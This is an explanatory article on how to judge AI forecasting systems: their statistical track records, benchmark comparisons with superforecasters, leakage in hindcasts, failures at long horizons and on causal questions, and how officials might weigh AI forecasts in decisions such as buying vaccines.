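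A developer could estimate the change by running both versions on the same old questions, but the newer version's training data may include the outcomes. Background material given to the models can also leak the outcomes. Jenkins and Cardei gave models background written by another language model. With no background, the models gave the actual outcome an average probability of 0.52. This rose to 0.69 when the model writing the background had access to the outcome, but only to 0.57 when it did not. Still, a check of the background written with access to the outcome found explicit leaks in only 1.67% of cases. Part of the gap between 0.69 and 0.57 may arise because the model without access found weaker evidence.

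Evaluators can also discount old results directly. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models that lets evaluators reuse earlier evidence "when justified". For example, if an old version made 80 correct calls and 20 wrong ones, an evaluator who counts each old result as a tenth of a new one would add 8 correct calls and 2 wrong ones to the Beta prior. The evaluator needs to justify that weight, preferably with measured changes between earlier versions.

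### Estimating difficulty and skill together

The AI and the systems in its comparison group may have answered questions of very different difficulty. Item response models, which psychologists developed for school tests, deal with this by estimating the difficulty of questions and the skill of forecasters together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

log-odds of a correct answer = skill − difficulty.

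Suppose that two AIs each get four out of five questions right, but an average forecaster would get 90% of the first AI's questions right and only 50% of the second's. If average skill is zero on a log-odds scale, the skill estimates are −0.8 for the first AI and 1.4 for the second. Partial pooling, with a standard normal prior for skill, shrinks them to −0.3 and 0.7.

*Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, by Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, extended this approach to probabilities. It used the forecasts of 241 people on 133 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its model allows questions to become easier as the resolution date approaches, so a bad early forecast counts less against a forecaster than a bad late one. The model explained 43% of the variation in forecasts that were not used to fit it,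 compared with about 15% for a model with only question effects and about 5% for one with only forecaster effects.

They then tested how well ten forecasts indicate a person's skill. For each measure, they compared forecasters' ranking after ten forecasts with their ranking on 66 others. The correlation was 0.48 for the Brier score, 0.59 for a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and 0.73 for the item response estimate. Ten forecasts were therefore quite informative, but the item response model also used the complete records of the other 90% of forecasters to estimate how hard each question was.

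The comparison is weak evidence for item response models because each measure was predicting its own later value, and a measure can be stable without measuring accuracy well. Across all forecasters, the item response estimate correlated at only 0.43 with accuracy by Brier score. It rewards extreme forecasts that turn out right and penalises extreme mistakes little, and Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a proper score. This would be dangerous for rare events, because an AI that gave every coup a probability near zero would be penalised only lightly when one occurred.

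*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by building proper scoring rules into the model. Its estimates from the first three years of Good Judgment data predicted forecasters' fourth-year Brier scores better than past Brier scores or Merkle's estimates did. This is stronger evidence because the Brier score is a proper score defined independently of the model.

Adjusting for differences between questions can also change conclusions about what makes forecasters better. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed Good Judgment data with an item response model and questioned the original finding that teamwork and training improved forecasting ability.

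An item response model would help with the five-question record only if many other forecasters had answered the same questions. The market price already gives some of the same information. For example, a price of 0.06 for the coup shows that most people expected no coup, so a low forecast from the AI was unremarkable.

### Bias, information and noise

Two AIs can have the same average score for different reasons, and some faults are easier to correct than others. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three sources of error and illustrates them with the example of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 25%.

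Forecasters are asked for the probability that a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses. One who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so these forecasts vary because the forecaster has information. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome. One who sees neither toss and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% instead of 25%, and this error is bias.

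In the model, an event happens when a hidden, normally distributed total of all relevant signals is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that total. Bias is the average error in the reading, information is the reading's covariance with the total, and noise is the rest of the reading's variance.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to Good Judgment forecasts made 30 days before resolution, using between 87 and 191 questions in each comparison. Untrained individuals had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for superforecasters. Lower noise accounted for about half of the modelled difference. Under the model, removing all noise would roughly halve the Brier score of a typical comparison group. Removing bias or supplying complete information would each provide about a quarter of the possible improvement.

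These estimates describe groups of dozens of people, and the model assumes that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise. Estimating these for each person would require knowing how much information every pair of forecasters shares, which the researchers had no practical way to determine. Five forecasts by one AI are far too few to estimate its bias, information and noise.

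One advantage of AI forecasters is that an official can ask them the same question repeatedly and measure how much their answers vary without waiting for any outcomes. If an AI's answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, this variation adds 0.0025 to its Brier score, and averaging five independent answers cuts that to 0.0005. Turtel and colleagues collected five answers to each of their 965 questions and found that models with similar scores had different mixtures of bias, information and noise. But noise in this breakdown also includes irrelevant evidence that the AI misreads in the same way every time, which repeated questions do not reveal.

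### When the cases are not exchangeable

Partial pooling treats the cases in a group as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the official has no reason to expect any one of them to be better than another. Clemente's batting titles broke this assumption because they were a reason to expect him to hit better than the other players. For AI forecasters, the assumption can fail because of the questions, the choice of comparison group or the links between systems.

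High-stakes questions may differ in kind from the rest. In the five-question calculation, the group's average has 86% of the weight, so 86% of any error in that average carries over to the estimate. If comparable systems have an average edge of zero across all questions but −0.02 on coups, the pooled estimate for coups is too high by 0.017, which is more than the estimated edge of 0.011. A hierarchical model can estimate a separate average for coups, but only with results on coups from many systems.

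People can also disagree about how to group the questions. Satopää and colleagues put bond yields, the Syrian civil war and Ebola in one class, because each question asked whether the status quo would change. Someone else might group coups with elections, or only with other coups, and get a different average.

Pooling can make a new system look better than it is if the comparison group includes only survivors. Suppose true edges have a mean of zero and a standard deviation, t, of 0.02, every system answers 100 questions like the five, and only those with above-average results stay in business. The survivors' average measured edge is 0.018. Their results also vary less than those of systems in general, so an analyst who sees only the survivors would estimate t at 0.008. The estimate for the AI with the five-question record would then be 0.020 instead of 0.011. Even an AI that only matched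 the market on its five questions would get an estimate of 0.018, almost entirely because of the survivors' good results. To avoid this, the group must include systems that failed or withdrew.

Systems that share a base model and read the same news are not independent samples of AI forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports that, on questions that resolved after June 2025, squared errors had an average correlation of 0.75 between two Claude models and 0.53 between a Claude model and a Qwen model. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome increases every sensible forecaster's error, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence of errors shared by the Claude models than the 0.75 alone.

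If the true edges of ten related systems also had a correlation of 0.75, those systems would provide as much information about the average edge of all AI forecasters as 1.3 unrelated ones. Their edges would have a spread of 0.01, half the 0.02 among unrelated systems. An official who used the 0.01 spread to judge an AI built on a different base model would give its five-question record a weight of 4% instead of 14%.

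Shared questions cause a similar problem. If twenty AIs answered the same five questions and all leaned away from the market in the same direction, they were lucky or unlucky together. Their average edge might be 0.078, the same as the first AI's and for the same reason, and shrinking the first AI's result towards that average would remove none of the luck. The comparison group therefore needs records on many other questions.

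## Whether success on ordinary questions carries over to high-stakes ones

Records on many other questions are fairly easy to get, because an AI can answer thousands of them for little money. Most of these questions have a yes-or-no answer and resolve within months, and many already have a market price. But an official deciding whether to send peacekeepers needs to know the chance of a war over several years and how much the peacekeepers would change it.

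### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench takes half its questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the other half from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported probable parity with superforecasters in July 2026, the best AI system, Cassi's, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for a difference from them. Leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real gap was more plausible for those systems. The Institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The July result was a little earlier than projected but well within that interval.

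The AIs and the superforecasters never answered the same questions. According to *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts on 21 July 2024, and by August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had resolved. The two types count equally in the overall score, so those 57 questions determine half of the human benchmark. The Institute adjusts scores for question difficulty, which allows a comparison, but a less precise one than if both groups had answered the same questions. On market questions, the superforecasters had an edge of 0.017 over the market (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035), and Cassi's system had an edge of 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040). If the errors in these figures are independent, the interval for Cassi's lead over the superforecasters runs from about −0.020 to 0.029. Cassi's system could therefore still be as far behind the superforecasters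 on market questions as the best language model was on the whole benchmark in October 2025.

The forecast horizons were also short. Cassi's entry is dated 10 May 2026, so when the Institute published its report on 16 July, none of the system's scored forecasts could have looked more than 67 days ahead. On data questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which requires only about ten days of results.

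Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the human benchmark was too low, because the superforecasters worked alone and under severe time pressure, although they do best in teams. The company also doubts that the questions resemble those decision-makers ask, since one of the Institute's examples of a market question was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the two-year-old forecasts.

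The market prices are a bigger problem for an official. Forecasters on the main leaderboard, including the superforecasters, could see a recent price for each market question. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models with and without that price. *The Copier Line* reports a median index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. These models had no search tools, so a full forecasting system's score would probably drop much less without the price. But a ministry that asks about an obscure border dispute will have no price to give the AI, and ForecastBench's main leaderboard is little evidence of how well the AI would do without one.

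Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts contain information that market prices lack. *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, tested its system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone. In a *Financial Times* test described by Good Judgment, an AI only matched the market on US interest rate decisions, and by its own account it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

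### Results by subject

Even a large set of questions may include few on war or politics. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* used 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. About half resolved after June 2025, and only 98 of those were about politics or geopolitics. The table shows Brier scores for three of the six models, none of which could search the web.

| Subject | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
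|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 |

Some of the wide spread in the geopolitics scores is luck. Judging by the intervals for all subjects combined, a score on 34 questions has a margin of error of about 0.07, so Sonnet 4.5 may be no better at geopolitics than at sports.

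The table also can't show which subjects the models are good at, because some subjects may have easier questions. A fair comparison needs the market's score on each subject, which the study did not collect.

### Hindcasts

In a hindcast, an AI forecasts an event that has already happened, supposedly without access to the outcome. Developers like hindcasts because thousands of resolved questions are available at once. But Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the outcome can reach the AI.

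The answer to a resolved question may be in the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model, but the date is approximate. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Using only questions that resolved after the model's release is safer, but a new model will have few of these.

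A model that can't search may benefit less than expected from having outcomes in its training data. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the four Claude models did no better on questions that resolved before 2025, whose outcomes could have been in their training data, than on questions that resolved after June 2025. However, the two sets contained different questions. Heavily traded questions were also relatively easy in the earlier set and relatively hard in the later one, which suggests that the models remembered some famous events.

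Search is harder to control. A search engine can limit results to pages from before a certain date, but pages often change without getting a new date, and an old article may have a sidebar of current headlines. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also reveal the future. When they searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Removing every page that reveals an outcome creates another bias, because some of those pages originally contained misleading information that the AI would have had to cope with.

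The choice of questions can give away the answer even if the AI has no later information. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher used the question to test an AI in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced from the date in this way.

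This fault is especially serious for high-stakes questions with distant deadlines. Suppose forecasters asked in 2023 whether each of 100 countries would have a coup by 2033, and four had one by 2025. Only those four questions have resolved, all as yes. In a hindcast on the resolved questions, an AI that gave every country a 90% chance would get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.01. The remedy is to use only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whatever the answer, but that leaves out nearly all long-range questions.

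Researchers who write questions afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because the reports are mostly about things that happened. One data set asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. On that data set's yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time by using such clues.

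Good results in hindcasts do not always carry over to real forecasts. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026), in *ChatMacro*, asked ChatGPT to forecast US inflation. When they told it to pretend the date was earlier, its forecasts were about as accurate as standard benchmarks, but its forecasts of inflation that was not yet known were largely inaccurate and out of date. *AIA Forecaster* is more encouraging. It claimed parity with superforecasters from hindcasts, after checking for leaks, and the system was then highly competitive with the market on a modest number of live questions.

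### Automatically generated questions

Another way to get a large sample is to have AI write questions about the near future and wait for the outcomes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch. AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, then rejected any that were vague, hard to check or poor tests of skill. They also removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions. About 350 of these concerned international security and diplomacy, including the war in Gaza and Iran's nuclear programme, so this set has far more questions of interest to a foreign ministry than the Polymarket sample.

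Other AI agents later looked up the outcomes. An expert then checked 100 questions by hand. Three had no valid answer, mostly because the agreed source did not publish the data. The agents had recorded four results wrongly, two through plain mistakes and two because they should have cancelled the question. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions are invalid (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the agents record 4.9% of results wrongly (1.6% to 9.8%). By comparison, Metaculus, where people write the questions, has cancelled about 8% of its questions.

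Errors of this size do little harm when the chances are near even, because a wrong yes is about as likely as a wrong no, but they matter much more for rare events, as explained earlier. The questions also had to resolve by the end of 2025, about ten weeks after the AI forecasters did their research. Within those limits, the more capable models did better. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179.

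### Consistency checks

Some errors can be found without knowing any outcomes. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and the chance of a coup within two years can't be lower than the chance within one. Suppose an AI gives a referendum a 0.60 chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 0.50 chance of failing. These add up to 1.10 instead of 1, so the AI's two errors add up to 0.10. The average of their squares is smallest when the errors are equal, at 0.05 each. The inconsistency therefore adds at least 0.05², or 0.0025, to the AI's average expected Brier score, whatever the true probability is.

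In general, if the two answers add up to 1 + e, the minimum penalty is e²/4. But the check sets no upper limit on the penalty, since an AI that answers 0.5 to everything passes perfectly. An AI can also pass by answering one question and subtracting that answer from one to get the other. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) mentions gaming as a weakness of such tests, but also notes that they have the great advantage of working on questions nobody can resolve yet.

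According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), early language models often failed the negation check. De Neufville writes that current forecasting agents understand that probabilities add up to 100% but still sometimes apply probability incorrectly. The simplest checks therefore no longer separate good systems from mediocre ones.

A more demanding check, suited to policy questions, is whether an AI's conditional forecasts agree with its overall forecast. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a war at 10% and the chance that peacekeepers will be sent at 50%, and says the chance of war is 12% if they are sent and 4% if they aren't. The last three numbers imply an overall chance of war of 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4%, or 8%, which contradicts the 10%. An official can run this check in minutes, and a failure is a good reason to distrust at least one of the numbers.

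Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Nobody seems to have measured how well consistency predicts accuracy on high-stakes questions. Even if consistent models have better Brier scores on ordinary questions, that may only be because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

### Long horizons and rapid growth

Simulated worlds allow researchers to test long-range forecasts without waiting. *ForecastBench-Sim* uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast what will happen up to 210 turns later. Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.287 for 150 turns and 0.264 for 210 turns. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at 150 and 210 turns.

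The game also provides many examples of disasters. In one analysis, a model gave a low estimate for each civilisation's treasury and a 10% chance that the true value would be lower. At the longest horizons, the true value was lower about half the time. An official who read such a forecast would have thought severe losses about a fifth as likely as they were.

More capable models can make worse long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 language models forecast a range of values instead of answering yes or no. They scored the forecasts by adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold, which penalizes a forecast that is wrong by a factor of a thousand far more than one that is wrong by a factor of two. In the strategy game Freeciv, the correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was 0.67 at the shortest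 horizon and −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02).

The researchers traced the reversal to rapid growth that suddenly stops. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics where infections grew exponentially until the authorities intervened, but 0.61 when growth was linear, even though the linear series had similar crashes. More capable models were better at spotting exponential growth, so they raised their high estimates further and made enormous errors once growth stopped. On 1,339 records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

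Most of these tests gave the models unlabeled numbers, whereas a real forecasting system would be told that it was dealing with an epidemic. Labeling the numbers as Covid-19 cases in a named country made the more capable models more accurate again, but similar labels made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation of the 1980s, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. Newer models may do better.

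The finding is still a serious warning about relying on yes-or-no benchmarks, because Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about the same games. If the question is whether cases will exceed 2,000, an AI that forecasts 3,000 cases and one that forecasts ten million may both give a probability of 95% and get the same score, even though the difference would matter greatly to a health ministry ordering hospital beds.

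### Conditional and causal questions

Officials often want answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if they adopt a policy. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025. It found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the task. In November 2026, researchers at the Institute told him that the best AIs were probably still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. The researchers would not guess whether the AIs were better or worse than an average intelligent person. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

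Testing a forecaster on conditional questions takes many more questions, because most are void when their condition isn't met. If governments adopt a policy in one case out of ten, nine out of ten questions of the form "if this policy is adopted" are void. On the assumptions used earlier, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 ordinary questions, so it would take about 3,500 conditional ones.

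A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead an official about what a policy does. Suppose that half of all disputes are tense. Governments send peacekeepers to 80% of tense disputes and 20% of calm ones, with these results:

| Dispute | Chance of war with peacekeepers | Chance of war without |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 5% | 10% |

Peacekeepers reduce the risk in both kinds of dispute, but 80% of disputes with peacekeepers are tense, compared with 20% of those without. The chance of war is therefore 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%, or 25%, given peacekeepers, and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%, without them. An AI that gave these conditional forecasts would be perfectly accurate, but an official who took them as advice would not send peacekeepers. The causal effect runs the other way, because the chance of war would be 17.5% if governments sent peacekeepers to every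 dispute and 25% if they sent them to none.

Alexander suggests asking the AI for a separate forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances, such as whether a dispute is tense or calm, and comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of people but practical with an AI. He knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works. The method fails if the AI leaves out a circumstance that matters.

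Nobody can observe both what happened with a real-world policy and what would have happened without it, but researchers can load a saved game of Freeciv, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* tried this in June 2026 by changing a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. For both changes, each of the nine models made forecasts that were closer, on average, to what then happened when it was told about the change.

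The forecasts may still have been far off. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 with an irrelevant condition added. When the condition was the real change of government, the score was 0.360, much worse than always answering 0.5. The model was therefore bad at working out what the new government would do, rather than at handling conditional wording. These were small pilots, presented only as demonstrations.

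### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

Nobody can yet score forecasts of catastrophes later this century, but researchers can check whether people with good short-term records agree about them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and climate change, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century. When the institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

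An official therefore can't settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists by siding with whoever has the better record so far. Short-term accuracy may still be useful for long-term forecasting, but nobody can know until the long-term questions resolve. With 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been detectable, but luck on 38 questions makes any real correlation look weaker. If half of the variation in measured accuracy was luck, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as only 0.14.

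The short-term results also show that good forecasters can do badly in fast-changing fields. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Superforecasters also expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They underestimated progress in AI, as with the Millennium Prize forecast, and overestimated it in clean energy, so an official can't correct their technology forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends, though that rule would do badly in an epidemic about to peak.

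### Two readings of the evidence

The case for relying on general skill is that the alternatives have no better record. No person or institution has a long list of resolved forecasts on catastrophes, and in the 2022 tournament, experts were no more accurate in their own fields than superforecasters. De Neufville, who doubted AI forecasters a year earlier, now thinks judgment matters less than he believed and thorough research matters more. Preseen's agent, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and that ability should be just as useful for a question about a coup.

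The opposing case is that nobody has shown that skill on ordinary questions carries over to high-stakes ones, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. *AIA Forecaster* notes that even superforecasters' ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to another. The measles and hyperinflation results are worse than a failure to transfer, because an official who chose the most capable model would have got a less accurate forecast.

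*ForecastBench-Sim* gives a rough measure of how well success on one kind of question carries over to another. Across 30 models, rankings on real data questions and in the simulated world had a correlation of 0.43, though with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. If an AI's edges on ordinary and high-stakes questions are also correlated at 0.43, we can reuse the earlier calculation for election questions. A system with a known edge of 0.03 on ordinary questions would then have a predicted edge of 0.013 on high-stakes ones and a 76% chance of beating the benchmark there.

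That calculation assumes that the average AI matches the benchmark on both kinds of question. If the average AI is 0.02 worse than the benchmark on high-stakes questions, the same system is predicted to be 0.007 worse than the benchmark on them and has only a 35% chance of beating it. Ordinary questions can help an official choose among AI systems, but no number of them can show how the average AI compares with the benchmark on high-stakes questions.

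## Deciding how far to rely on an AI forecast in policy

Officials often have to decide before anyone can make that comparison. When a health ministry hears of an outbreak abroad, it may have only days to order vaccine, and its most detailed forecast may come from an AI with only five resolved high-stakes questions. Whether to act on the forecast depends not only on the AI's record but also on what acting would cost and what it would prevent.

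### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event happened. If the event has probability p, acting prevents an expected loss of pL, so it pays when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

Under the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists apply to decisions such as whether to grit the roads, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of the harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If vaccine costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage in an epidemic, buying it pays when the chance of an epidemic is above 10%.

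L includes only the damage that the action would prevent. If an epidemic would cost £300 million and a vaccine would prevent a third of that, L is £100 million. At a panel described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, argued for judging disaster management by the damage it prevents, for example by whether 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. C should include indirect harms, such as the trust a ministry loses after a false alarm.

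Officials can't apply the rule without a number for p, which experts often don't give. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, told the same panel that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. If the threshold is 50%, an official who hears that phrase can't tell whether to act. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that US intelligence agencies state likelihoods as explicit percentages.

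### An epidemic at 4% or 20%

Suppose the AI gives the epidemic a 20% chance and a prediction market gives it 4%. The ministry should buy the vaccine if the AI is right and should not if the market is. Let w be the probability that the AI rather than the market is the right guide. The figure to use is then

0.20w + 0.04(1 − w) = 0.04 + 0.16w,

which passes 10% when w is above 0.375.

An official who starts with a w of 0.25 has odds of 1 to 3 on the AI. The Bayes factor of 2.5 from the five-question record raises w to 0.46 and the chance of an epidemic to 11.3%, so the ministry should buy. But if the official noticed the AI only because of its success, the same record has a Bayes factor of about 1.3. That raises w only to 0.30 and the chance of an epidemic to 8.8%, so the ministry should not buy.

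The five questions were also about politics, not disease. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that accuracy on politics is related to accuracy on disease. The record then raises w for the epidemic to 0.35, halfway between 0.25 and 0.46. The chance of an epidemic is 9.6%, so the ministry again should not buy.

*AIA Forecaster* reports good results from combining AI and market forecasts. This gives some support to averaging the two, but the results don't show how much weight an official should give a different AI.

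Buying the vaccine saves £10 million on average, after its cost, if the AI is right, and wastes £6 million on average if the market is right. With w at 0.46, the expected gain from buying is only £1.3 million. Knowing for certain which forecast was right would be worth another £3.3 million, because the ministry could avoid a wasted purchase. Consulting epidemiologists for a few days would therefore be well worth the expense, provided the vaccine would still arrive in time.

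### Cheap steps and irreversible ones

The official puts the chance of an epidemic at 8% before seeing the five-question record and at 11.3% after. The record therefore changes the decision only for actions with a threshold between 8% and 11.3%. The official should take cheaper actions even without the record, and the record isn't enough to justify more expensive ones. The costs below are invented, and the last column uses a starting w of 0.25.

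| Step | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold | w needed | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing in hospitals | £2m | £40m | 5% | 0.06 | none |
| Buying vaccine | £10m | £100m | 10% | 0.375 | 1.8 |
| Closing schools | £180m | £1,000m | 18% | 0.875 | 21 |

Reaching a factor of 21 would typically take more than 90 questions like the five, even if the AI's probabilities were exactly right. If the threshold were above 20%, no track record could justify acting on this forecast, because even the AI's own probability would be below the threshold.

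The ministry needs less evidence for a step it can stop partway. Suppose the vaccine maker accepts a £2 million deposit now and the other £8 million in a month, when early case counts will have shown whether the AI or the market was right. The ministry then completes the purchase if the AI was right, gaining £10 million on average, and cancels if the market was right, losing £2 million. The deposit is worth paying when 10w is greater than 2(1 − w), so w has to be above 0.17 instead of 0.375. Even an official who had seen no record, and so had a w of 0.25, should pay it.

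Some steps cost little money but are hard to undo. If a foreign ministry publicly accuses a neighbour of preparing an invasion because an AI forecast a 20% chance of one, it can't undo the damage if no invasion comes. Officials should include that damage in C, so a step that costs little money may still need strong evidence.

### How governments use AI forecasts

Several governments and international bodies already use or test AI forecasts, but it's much easier to find out who uses a system than how accurate it has been. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (May 2026) reported that Integrated Strategic Forecasting, an AI system that the American think tank RAND completed in February, gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. Many experts would have given a lower figure. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted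 its inputs or outputs, though RAND normally does this for government agencies. The forecasts agencies receive may therefore be better than this one.

The outcome in Iran will be only weak evidence of the system's accuracy. If an expert had put the chance of the regime falling at 5%, its survival would favour the expert over RAND's system by a factor of only 1.2, and its fall would favour the system by a factor of 4. RAND does not seem to have published a scored record for the system, but it keeps a public archive of an earlier programme, now closed, that combined forecasts from several thousand people. The archive includes scores for 298 of the programme's 409 questions. It is a good model for recording AI forecasts, but it can't show how accurate the new system is.

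RAND also wants its system to guide policy. Anthony Vassalo of RAND said the results show policymakers how sanctions, diplomacy or support for civil society would shift the probabilities (Naik, 2026, *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models*). These are causal forecasts, and there is much less evidence that AI can make them well than there is for ordinary forecasts.

Most of the conflict models in official use are statistical or machine-learning systems that learn from data on past violence, not language models. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, from the non-profit ACLED. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Researchers at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich are building a "prediction hub" for Germany's defence ministry that will also analyse images from satellites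 and drones.

The Economist illustrates CAST's accuracy with its correct prediction that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. If the true average rates were two battles and four attacks a month, and events occurred independently, even a model using these rates would predict both numbers exactly only about 5% of the time. Luck therefore played a large part in this success, and a model that covers many regions every month will have some others like it.

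Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only where fighting has already begun. He considers all of them unreliable at predicting new conflicts. A model can score well on average by predicting that existing wars will continue, but this is little help to an official who wants warning of a new one.

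Naik reports a more striking record from the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft, whose model has "correctly predicted" six of seven government collapses since October 2023. This record covers only governments that fell, so a reader also needs to know how many flagged governments survived. If the model had flagged half of all countries at random, it would have caught at least six of the seven about 6% of the time, and anyone who flagged the most unstable half would have done much better. Verisk also says that in early January 2026, about a month and a half before war broke out in Iran, its newer war model would have given a 66% chance of war there. This is a hindcast, because the company released that model in late May. The model's training data ended in 2022, but Verisk could still have made other choices about the model after the war began.

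Humanitarian agencies need to know how many people will need help, and where. According to The Economist, the International Organisation for Migration, a UN body, forecast that conflict and natural disasters would displace 304,362 people in Somalia in the three months from April 2026. On 20 April, with more than two-thirds of that period still to come, one of its data scientists said the forecast might be only a few percent off. A range such as 250,000 to 370,000 would have been more useful than a single exact figure, because an agency ordering tents has to plan for the high end.

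The UK has published its rules for using AI in defence but not its results. A junior defence minister told Parliament, in *Armed Forces* (Pollard, 2025), that intelligence assessments using AI must meet the same standards of objectivity, rigour and auditability as any others. The rules seem looser for policy papers. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what an AI produces. The ministry might therefore be unable to later find an AI forecast that influenced a policy paper and check it against the outcome.

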